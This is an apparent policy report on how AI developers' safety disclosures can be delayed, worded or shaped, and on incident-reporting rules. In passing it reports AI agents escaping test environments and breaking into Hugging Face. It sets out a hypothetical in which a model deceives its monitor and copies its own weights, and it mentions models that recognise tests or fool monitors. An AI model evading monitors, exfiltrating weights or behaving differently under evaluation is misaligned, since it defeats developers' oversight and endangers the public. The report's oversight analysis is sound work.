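But a redline doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones. This one had 15 marked passages, six of them editorial, and Anthropic did not say anywhere whether the two less visible changes made the policy stricter or looser. Readers had to work that out themselves, which is manageable with 15 passages but much harder with a full rewrite.

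A company can also replace a file without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless. In one, from early 2025, Meta deleted a few words from its framework so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model. The new file was still called version 1.1, so readers needed a copy of the old one to notice the difference.

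### How far to trust the figures

The strict rate is fairly robust. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, it fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partially announced.

Claude models did much of the classification, and Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled disagreements. No other person independently checked the classifications. Two further Claude models reclassified a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. Their agreement scores were only about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Still, their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

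Another possible source of bias is that Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but using human coders would remove the doubt.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. In the made-up revision, suppose one of the three silent changes concerned a promise to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks every quarter. Counting that promise as three commitments would raise the strict rate from 60% to 67% and the lenient rate from 30% to 42%, although the documents are the same. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the actual rates fell from 64% to 49% (strict) and from 30% to 20% (lenient).

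Finally, the study has no comparison group. Companies may describe changes to their privacy policies just as badly.

### Concealment or ordinary oversight

Changelog writers record the changes they meant to make, usually theme by theme, and can miss individual sentences that changed along the way. This would explain why companies described a third of the changes only by topic, but not why they omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings. Careless drafters should forget both about equally often, but on the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

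Zhu thinks this gap fits better with a theory from sociology that organisations show outsiders a reassuring formal structure and say less about how they loosen it. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to deceive, since changelog writers may be keen on the new measures they helped design.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those had four strengthenings or fewer, and if chance alone decided the gap's direction in each revision, at least seven of the eight would match about 7% of the time. Zhu also classified a change as a weakening if it made a framework stricter in one respect and looser in another. If a company described only the stricter half of such a change, it could count under Zhu's rules as a partially announced weakening, which might create part of the gap.

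On the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%). Companies left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but they were more likely to mention a weakening without saying it was one. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress doubling from its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the doubling and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

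Some companies announced changes that made them look bad. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI disclosed that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. A company set on concealment would presumably have hidden these changes first. But there are counterexamples. In 2024 Anthropic replaced an earlier promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's account.

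The data weakly favour flattering description over accidental omission, and they provide little evidence of deliberate concealment. The effect on a reader is much the same whichever explanation is correct.

### Justifying a change and restating a figure

California's SB 53 (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12) requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't have to list what changed or keep the old version available. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further by requiring signatories to provide a changelog of how and why the framework changed and to send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

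A company can probably meet the Californian duty without telling readers much. Gallagher notes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The duty therefore presumably applies to that document and not to the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026 Anthropic revised the compliance framework's risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This justification doesn't reveal whether the tiers became stricter. When Zhu looked, Anthropic had also withdrawn the earlier versions, so nobody outside the company could check. Zhu wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction.

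Accounting rules are stricter because they protect the comparison between years. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, which companies in many countries follow, a company may change an accounting policy only if another standard requires it or the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. It generally has to recalculate the earlier figures it presents as if the new policy had always applied. It must also disclose what a voluntary change is, why it was made and, where practicable, how it affects each line of the accounts that changes. According to the IASB's reasoning, as published by New Zealand's standard-setter, XRB, the IASB removed an option in an older version of the standard that let companies leave past figures alone and put the whole adjustment into the current year's profit.

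The hypothetical developer raised its monitoring coverage from 60% to 86% by no longer counting short automated jobs. Under a rule like the IASB's, it would also have to restate the previous quarter's figure as 86%. In California, it would at most have to justify the change, and only if the definition was part of its framework.

The accounting rule has gaps. A company can leave earlier figures unchanged if recalculating them is impracticable, for example because it would have to guess what managers intended at the time, though it has to explain why. It also doesn't have to recalculate past figures when it changes an estimate, such as the share of customers it expects never to pay.

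American companies that voluntarily change an accounting method must show that the new method is preferable and restate earlier periods, according to Audit Analytics' *Trends in Preferability Letters*. They must also file a letter from their independent accountant agreeing that the new method is preferable. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), pointing to industry practice may not be enough to justify the change. AI developers face no such test when they loosen a commitment because competitors have not made it.

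The closest financial equivalent to an AI safety figure is a measure a company defines itself, such as daily active users or the number of data breaches. The rules for changing these measures are less strict. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2020), the SEC told companies that change such a measure to consider disclosing what changed, why, and how it affects earlier figures, and to consider recalculating those figures if the change is significant.

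Restating a figure also doesn't show whether the new standard is good. Gallagher points out that AI developers write their own frameworks, whereas companies don't write the accounting standards they report under. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its compliance framework, but Gallagher thinks this would prove little because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

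## Incident reports and the start of the reporting clock

Many of the methods described so far work only if the company knows a date in advance. Requiring companies to report whenever something goes wrong could counter these methods, since nobody can prepare for an accident the way English hospitals prepared for their measurement week. But with most event-triggered disclosures, as with Anthropic's off-cycle analyses, the company itself decides whether a reportable event has happened and when it found out.

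### The SEC's rule on cyber incidents

The best-documented example comes from cybersecurity. An SEC (2023) rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a serious cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form American companies use for urgent news. The four days run from the day the company decides that the incident is "material", not from the attack or its discovery. An incident counts as material if a reasonable investor would very probably care about it when deciding what to do with the shares.

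The SEC considered letting companies wait until their next quarterly or annual report to disclose an incident. It decided against this because two companies with similar incidents could then report at about the same time even if one had known for months and the other for days.

The SEC also foresaw that companies might delay the decision to push back the deadline. Its first draft required them to decide "as soon as reasonably practicable", but companies objected that this would rush them, and the final rule requires a decision "without unreasonable delay". The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the usual time and extending the company's own deadlines for assessing severity during an attack. A company that knows attackers have taken a large amount of important data can't wait for every detail before deciding.

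These examples compare a company with its own normal practice, and the SEC says that following normal practice is enough to show good faith. This standard catches a company that slows down after an attack but seems to do little about one that set up slow procedures beforehand.

The final rule also dropped the draft's requirement that companies state whether the incident is continuing, whether they have fixed it and whether data was compromised, except where these facts are part of the material impact. If the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, a company can delay its report, usually by up to 60 days and in extraordinary cases by up to 120.

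A separate section of the annual report covers how the company manages cyber risks and who oversees them. The section doesn't have to list the incidents the company judged immaterial, so an investor can't use it to check those judgments.

### How companies have used the rule

*Lessons Learned* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, reviews the first year of filings. The 26 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 took a median of 4.5 business days from detecting the incident to disclosing it, and a mean of 7.9. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, which is faster than the rule requires.

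This is reassuring only about those 26 companies. A company that took three months to decide that an incident was immaterial would not be in the sample. Many of the 26 also filed without having found a material impact. Only seven described one in their first filing, and two more did so later. The median is therefore weak evidence of how long companies take to reach a finding.

The early filings annoyed the SEC's staff, who thought that immaterial incidents under a heading for material ones would confuse investors. In May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division encouraged companies to put incidents that were immaterial, or that they had not yet assessed, under a different heading, such as Item 8.01 (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024)). Item 8.01 is a voluntary category for "other events". Debevoise's counts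 show how quickly companies followed the advice:

| Companies disclosing a cyber incident | Item 1.05 (compulsory) | Item 8.01 (voluntary) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Rest of 2024 | 9 | 28 | 37 |

Companies were disclosing more incidents than before, but someone who counted only the mandatory reports would have concluded that serious incidents had fallen by almost half.

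The pattern has lasted. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to classify filings by their content, and found that about two-thirds of the cyber incidents disclosed since the rule took effect were reported outside Item 1.05. SEC staff recommended this practice and investors got the news, so it isn't evidence of evasion. But a company that files under Item 8.01 has not conceded that the incident is material, so the four-day clock has not started. Three companies first used Item 8.01 and later filed again under Item 1.05.

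Some companies also disclosed very little in their filings. Between May and July 2024 the SEC's staff sent 14 letters about Item 1.05 filings, asking companies why they had used that item or what harm they had left out. AT&T, for example, had disclosed that hackers took call and text records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not yet determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. The staff asked for more detail and rejected AT&T's argument that an incident could be material without any material impact to disclose.

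Companies have to update their first filing within four business days of learning any required information that was missing from it. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that these updates often don't make clear when the company learned the new information. Without that date, an outsider can't tell whether the update was on time.

As of February 2025, the SEC had not punished anyone under the new rule. Its closest case concerned a 2021 attack on the bank Flagstar. Flagstar told investors it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information", although according to the SEC it had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' data. Flagstar corrected the statement 15 days later and paid $3.5 million without admitting the SEC's findings. The SEC had a strong case because the statement was specific and false, and a vaguer one would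 have been much harder to challenge.

The rule may not last in its present form. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists 2025 responses to a petition to rescind Item 1.05.

### Releasing bad news when few people are watching

After the reporting clock starts, a company can still choose the day and hour of its announcement. According to public relations folklore, Friday afternoon is the time to choose, and researchers have tested whether this works.

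DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied about 144,000 profit announcements by American companies from 1995 to 2006. They measured how far share prices moved in the first two days after a surprise and drifted over roughly the next 75 trading days. When companies announced on a Friday, the immediate reaction was 15% weaker, the later drift was 70% stronger, and trading volume around the announcement was 8% lower.

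In their model, some investors are distracted on Fridays and catch up later, so the choice of day doesn't change where the share price ends up. Saving bad news for Friday therefore helps only managers who care about the short-term price. Friday announcements did contain worse news on average.

The result has not held up well. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, pointed out that companies that announce on Fridays differ from other companies in that investors react weakly to their news on every day of the week. After correcting for this, they found no evidence that investors pay less attention on Fridays.

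The time of day seems to matter more. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), the same three researchers found that companies announce their worst earnings on Friday evenings, after the market has closed. They found robust evidence of opportunism only in that slot, including insiders who then traded in the direction of the news. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* found that managers report bad news after hours, on days when many other companies are reporting, and with less advance notice. It found that they also report bad news on Fridays, but it didn't find lower attention then, so some managers may be choosing Fridays because they mistakenly believe fewer people are paying attention.

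Companies have more choice over when to report events than over when to report earnings, which is partly routine, and the evidence on event reports is similar. *Are managers strategic in reporting non-earnings news?* examined non-earnings Form 8-K filings from 2005 to 2013 and found that companies tended to report negative news after trading hours. An earlier version, *The Opportunistic Reporting of Material Events* (2013), found that listed companies were also more likely to delay negative news. Companies can also create a distraction. In a sample of nearly 50,000 filings, those with bad news were 7% more likely than others to coincide with a press release about unrelated good news (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Companies Distract Investors When Disclosing Bad News* (2022)).

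The study closest to AI incidents concerns data breaches. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, used the Wall Street Journal to measure how crowded the business news was on each day from 2008 to 2018. Companies announced 4.4% more breaches on days that were predictably busier by one standard deviation. The shift was small overall but larger for severe breaches and those with causes inside the company, which a company would most want to go unnoticed. The median fall in a company's market value was $347 million on an average news day and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

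Foerderer told TUM School of Management (2022) that longer deadlines give companies more room to plan their announcements. This is a good argument for short deadlines for public reports. It matters less for confidential reports to a state office, which has to read them even on a busy news day.

### What counts as an AI incident

California gives frontier developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. If they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Kodama and Chen list four types of incident:

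- death or injury because a developer lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury after someone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get around the developer's controls

The first three types of incident require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the theft would not be reportable. The fourth type doesn't require harm, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

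New York's law will allow 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines by the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Under the Code, the clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. The Code also requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of its resolution.

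The American definitions seem to miss most of what has gone wrong so far. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents, made public between February and September 2026, in which AI agents broke rules or got out of their test environments. They think nearly all of them fall outside California's definition, though they leave the final word to lawyers. The definition is presumably narrow partly to spare the state hundreds of trivial reports. But it also means that the state office might have received no reports in 2026, despite everything that happened that year.

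The other weak point is the word "discovering", which the law doesn't define. Mondaq advises company lawyers to define such terms themselves. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the definition could affect when the reporting clock starts. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

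OpenAI reported very promptly if the clock started on 20 July, but took more than seven weeks if it started at the first warning. The later date is fairer for the break-in, which had not happened in May. In May, OpenAI could have reported only that agents were getting out of their test environment, and the law probably didn't require a report because this had hurt nobody.

The clock also doesn't start until the company notices the incident, and Anthropic at first missed the one from January. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases it disclosed. A deadline that starts at discovery slightly penalises companies that look hard for incidents, because they will have more to report.

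The EU Code partly corrects for this. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must watch outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report problems. In late 2025, the institute looked for developers' own frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Unpublished frameworks may exist, since OpenAI told the institute it had formal incident response plans.

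### One incident under four rules

Suppose that in March 2027, during ordinary internal work at a listed AI developer, a model disguises what it is doing and gets past the company's monitor. It copies its own weights to an outside server, but nobody is hurt.

- Monday 1 March: the model copies the weights.
- Tuesday 2 March: an automated alert flags unusual traffic.
- Tuesday 9 March: engineers confirm what the model did.
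- Wednesday 17 March: a committee concludes that the incident meets the states' definition and is material to investors.

The company could argue that any of the last three dates was the moment it found out. Each gives a different deadline:

| Rule | Time allowed | From the alert | From the engineers' confirmation | From the committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 17 March | 24 March | 1 April |
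| New York | 72 hours | 5 March | 12 March | 20 March |
| EU Code (cybersecurity breach) | 5 days | 7 March | 14 March | 22 March |
| SEC | 4 business days | does not apply | does not apply | 23 March |

(The table assumes that New York's clock could start at the same moments as California's.)

Under the most natural reading of the Californian and EU rules, the clock starts with the engineers' confirmation, although the alert might be enough under the EU Code if it had identified the model. Under the SEC's rule, the clock clearly starts with the committee's decision.

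New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the company gains 15 days in both states by using the committee's date instead of the alert's. A short deadline limits what a company can do after the clock starts but doesn't affect when it starts. If the committee decided that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, neither state would receive an incident report, though the EU still would.

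### Whether event reports can replace regular ones

The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), written during the debate over half-yearly company accounts, argues for caring less about how often companies report. It argues that fixed dates encourage companies to arrange their decisions around the financial calendar, which can delay important news. It proposes a new Form 8-K item, modelled on the cybersecurity rule, for AI incidents that materially affect the company, and a permanent section on AI in the annual report.

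The council also collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned business matters, such as partnerships and financial results, and hardly any concerned safety. The largest technology companies each filed between 9 and 14. So companies rarely volunteer bad news about AI on this form, but they would probably report some if a compulsory item required it.

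The council's proposal addresses the problem of vague triggers by suggesting that unusual changes in figures companies already track, such as the rate of harmful outputs or the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards, should prompt an internal review of whether to report. A numerical trigger is harder to postpone than a judgment, though the company would still choose the number.

The council says the cyber rule "seems to have worked" and that enforcement has been strong. That is too generous, because many disclosures have moved to the voluntary item and the SEC had brought no case under the rule by early 2025. A trigger based on effects on the company would also miss dangers that fall mostly on other people, such as a model evading its monitor, which might matter a great deal to the public but hardly affect the company's revenue that year.

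The main argument for keeping regular reports, such as quarterly ones, is that the regulator knows at once when one is missing. If a developer sends no incident report, though, the regulator can't tell whether it had no incident, failed to notice one, judged one too minor to report, or hid one.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a reportable incident in a given quarter, and that developers fail to report half of these. When the regulator hears nothing, the chance that there was an incident is still about 11% (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Now suppose the developer also has to sign a quarterly statement that it had no incidents, and that half of those who would have kept quiet report the incident instead of signing. The chance of an unreported incident then falls to about 6% (0.05 ÷ 0.85). The statement helps with incidents that a developer would have hidden or talked itself out of reporting,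 but not with those it never noticed.

Regular reports can also give the total number of runs, which lets readers work out how often incidents occur. When the UK's AI Security Institute described its own incident, it disclosed that agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that this was the only report in their collection with such a total. If a company reports only incidents, readers can't tell whether ten incidents occurred in 122 runs or in a million, and the two would call for very different responses.

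The council doesn't really dispute this, since it says event reports alone are insufficient and wants an annual section too. The disagreement is mainly about frequency, and a year is a long time to wait for a missing report when a company may release several models in the meantime. Also, only people who know a report was due can notice that it is missing, and in California the public doesn't know.

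## How AI safety figures could be timed or shaped

Developers have been filing regular AI safety reports for only about a year, so most evidence on how organisations manipulate regular reports comes from other industries.

| Case | What moved | How easily it moved back | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's Repo 105 | up to $50 billion of debt | in seven to ten days, at slightly more than the cost of an ordinary repo | a court-appointed examiner with internal daily figures |
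| European dealers at quarter-end | 18% of their repo borrowing | within days | confidential daily data, with American dealers as a comparison |
| Large banks at year-end | derivatives positions | by the next quarter | quarterly data on banks near and far from a threshold |
| Companies near a profit target | accounting estimates, research and maintenance spending | estimates correct themselves, but spending cuts can do lasting damage | gaps in the profits of thousands of companies, and executives' own answers |
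| American air monitoring | pollution on one day in six | the next day | a satellite that passed over every day |
| English emergency departments | staff and beds for one week | within a week, though extra shifts and cancelled operations were costly | a survey of doctors, and waiting-time records |
| Volkswagen | emission controls | at once, by software | researchers who tested the cars on the road |
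| American injury logs | injuries, from "recordable" to "first aid" | no need to move them back | clinicians' accounts, hospital and insurance records |

Most of these changes took little effort and lasted only days. Exposing them usually required a second record that the organisation had not prepared for the report. The profit studies are the main exception because they used published figures, but they required data from thousands of companies, and researchers still dispute the results.

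Gaming is also easy in AI, because many of a developer's safety measures are software settings that staff can change in minutes, much as Volkswagen's cars switched modes. It is less clear whether anyone would detect such a change.

### Looser definitions, better records

An AI safety figure is harder to interpret than a bank's leverage ratio. The Basel Committee defines what banks report and OSHA defines a recordable injury, but Charnock and colleagues note that no standard procedure exists for reporting on models in internal use. Documents about public models are not very uniform either. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, a document that describes the model, and about three-quarters included some safety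 information. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings and did not explain how anyone had tested the model, so readers could not compare developers. (Anyone can download these models. The largest closed developers generally publish more.)

The measures also change with each model. In CoBench, the test that Anthropic used to see how well its models could substitute for its researchers, the models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to thezvi, Anthropic leaves out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview can reliably diagnose. This keeps the test difficult, but the scores then depend on which model Anthropic used to filter the problems. If Anthropic filtered them again with a stronger model, every score would probably fall, and readers could not compare the new scores with the old ones. The banking studies worked partly because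 the same measures stayed in use for years.

AI developers, however, have much better records than most factories. Nobody can go back and sample a factory's air on a day that was missed, but a developer that keeps its transcripts can search them again with better tools. It can also replay an event. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on real computer systems, it restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw, to see whether they would act differently.

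Checking a report against internal records can also be quick. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review took 24 minutes. It was hardly independent, since a Claude model was checking claims about Claude models, but an outside auditor could use a different model in the same way.

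Record-keeping can fail, as it did when the setting that turned off Anthropic's bioweapons filters for contractors also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic could check the conversations later only because it still had the raw transcripts.

### Dangerous-capability tests

These tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The easiest way for a company to get a reassuring result is to put less effort into elicitation. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a hacking test on each attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, it scores about 5%. If they count the best of ten attempts, it scores about 40%, and with 50 attempts it scores about 92%. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model may have no chance at all on the hardest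 tasks. But if a company's framework required stronger safeguards at a score of 20%, the company could get a result above or below that threshold by changing the number of attempts.

Testing with less effort saves money. The lower effort shows in the test settings, such as the number of attempts and the computing budget. Outsiders can repeat the test with more effort if the model is public, but not if it is internal.

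Anthropic admitted omitting techniques from some tests in 2024, including best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers ask the model to reason step by step before answering. In one area, its tests were also not designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for. Anthropic said it had begun tracking such gaps systematically, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits it with "strong elicitation".

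A developer can also choose which version of a model to test. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, and other large developers presumably have a similar choice. Testing an earlier or weaker version takes no extra work, and it may be more practical because the final version often doesn't exist until shortly before the company wants to use it. thezvi notes that most or all of the evidence in Anthropic's reviews before internal deployment comes from older snapshots of the model. He dislikes this but accepts that avoiding it would be expensive. The test logs should include the version used, so naming it beside each result in the report would remove most of the doubt.

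One public dispute is about which model Google was using when it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, in February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's risk evaluations still applied, and later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible but unproven, since a mode that uses more computing power on each problem can score higher with the same model.

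A company can change the threshold without changing the tests. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August report that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic disclosed the change, and a more precise threshold may well be better.

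Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which can distort a result even if the developer makes every choice fairly.

### Refusals and misuse

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and a company can raise it by testing the model on easier requests. Suppose a model refuses 99% of blunt requests and 80% of cleverly disguised ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, the refusal rate is 89.5%. If nine in ten requests are blunt, the rate rises to 97.1%, although the model is the same.

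The company could instead make its filters stricter for a few days. Stricter filters would also block more harmless questions, such as biology homework, and the sudden rise would annoy customers and leave evidence. For public models, this is probably the riskiest figure to manipulate, because outsiders can send their own requests on any day.

Outsiders can't check misuse rates directly, because only the company sees what its users do. The rates also depend on how the company defines misuse. After Anthropic discovered a gap in its filters for contractors, it had a Claude model search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. According to The Next Web, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Depending on the definition, the company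 could report 1,197, 62 or zero cases of misuse from the same search.

### Incident counts

A company can keep its incident count low by not looking for incidents, which also saves money. Anthropic began the search that uncovered its first three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and it published the results nine days later. A company that expected bad news could have delayed such a search until after its next report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic timed its search this way, and its publication of the results two weeks before a Risk Report is evidence against it.

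The number also depends on the unit. Anthropic counted seven test runs as four incidents because four of the runs were against the same target. Either number is defensible, but a company that switched from counting runs to counting incidents between two reports could appear to have improved.

The transcripts record what happened, but a later search finds only what its tools can detect. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts began with a simple scan for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic also tested some of its new monitors on the known incidents. The monitors missed the most worrying one because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

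### Monitoring, staff and computing

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitors all but 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents, and that the remainder comes mainly from bespoke or local setups. Coverage may be almost complete, but the percentage could be different if it were measured by something other than traffic. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 teams run unmonitored setups that produce 0.1% of all messages. The company then monitors 99.9% of messages but only 95% of teams. If those setups belong to the teams doing the most sensitive research, the 95% figure is more useful.

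A company could also define "monitored" traffic as everything it logs, everything it samples from, or only what a monitor reads. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's system, the company checks different types of traffic at very different rates and logs some traffic without monitoring it.

Raising real coverage for a few days takes extra computing power, while changing the definition of coverage does not. The increase would show up in both the daily logs and the monitoring system's computing bill.

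The share of staff who work on safety is harder to change temporarily, because hiring people for ten days makes little sense, but relabelling existing staff is very easy. A company with 2,000 employees, 100 of whom work on safety, can raise the share from 5% to 8% by counting 60 security engineers as safety staff. thezvi mentions an extreme case, in which Elon Musk said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety. On that view, xAI could report either 0% or 100%. A sudden relabelling would show up in payroll records and old organisation charts, and former employees might mention it.

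The actual share of computing devoted to safety is easier to change, since a company can save up safety experiments and run them all just before the reporting date. It can also choose the unit of measurement, and different units can produce very different results. Charnock and colleagues would accept arithmetic operations, hours of processor time or tokens (small pieces of text) for a related figure, the share of internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. If safety monitoring accounts for 10% of a company's tokens but uses a small model that needs a tenth as much computing per token as the company's other models, it accounts for only about 1% of the operations.

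### Time taken to fix faults

Suppose a developer finds ten faults in its safeguards during a quarter. It fixes eight of them in five days each, and the other two have been open for 80 days when the quarter ends. The average time to fix a fault is five days if the developer counts only fixed faults, but 20 days if it includes the open ones at their current age. The developer therefore has a reason to fix the easy faults first and leave the difficult ones until after the report.

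This manipulation is among the more harmful because it leaves a dangerous fault open for longer. It is also among the easier to detect, provided the company's fault-tracking system records when staff opened and closed each case.

A reported response time also depends on when the count starts. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors had obtained a key giving them access to models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that the access had been open for several weeks. A report that gave only one of these times would mislead readers about the other.

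### Launching a model just after the coverage date

A developer can also leave every figure unaltered but wait until the day after the coverage date to start using a new model internally. The report is then accurate, but it doesn't reflect the company's use of that model.

A company could keep a model out of the regular reports for months by delaying its launch until the day after a coverage date. If the model is ready on 10 July and the coverage date is 15 July, the company has to wait six days, which could slow a developer that relies on its models for research. Access logs would show when staff first used the model. Three launches in a row on the day after a coverage date would be difficult to explain as coincidence, though a single one could be.

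thezvi reports that Anthropic first used Model 2 in a limited way, in places with better controls. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a launch may have no single obvious date, which leaves the company some room to choose one.

Anthropic's policy reduces the benefit of timing an internal launch to fall between Risk Reports. If the company decided between reports to start using a model internally, each report that covers the model has to review that decision and discuss whether it still looks reasonable. Readers should therefore learn about the launch eventually.

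### Late and missing safety documents

Developers have published safety documents late. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson described the card as "forthcoming" on 2 April, but that it had still not appeared a week later. The card was six pages long when it came out. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager", according to Fortune, while Google said it was inaccurate to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool.

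Google considered the release a "preview" and planned to publish a detailed technical report only after the model family became generally available, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company decides when to stop calling a model a preview, so it also controls when a deadline tied to general availability starts.

xAI went further. In February 2025 it published an eight-page draft of its safety framework, which applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development". It promised a revised version but missed its own deadline in May, as *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* describes, and published a fuller one in August. In between, it released Grok 4 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details.

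None of this shows that a company delayed a document to hide a bad result. Commercial haste explains the delays at least as well.

Disclosure timing has since improved. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the release date. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, though some lacked numerical thresholds or properly independent audits. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index also found the largest developers had weakened important commitments, so a document published on time may contain weaker commitments than before.

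### No established case so far

There appears to be no established case of an AI developer manipulating a periodic safety figure. The late documents were tied to releases, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of a rule.

Gallagher reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the MASK benchmark, just inside the company's 50% limit. The closeness is suspicious, but xAI may have made the model more honest until it met the limit, as the limit was meant to encourage. It may instead have trained the model on something very similar to the benchmark, or the score may be a coincidence. One score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Burgstahler and Dichev could detect a pattern in small profits only because they had data on thousands of companies, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

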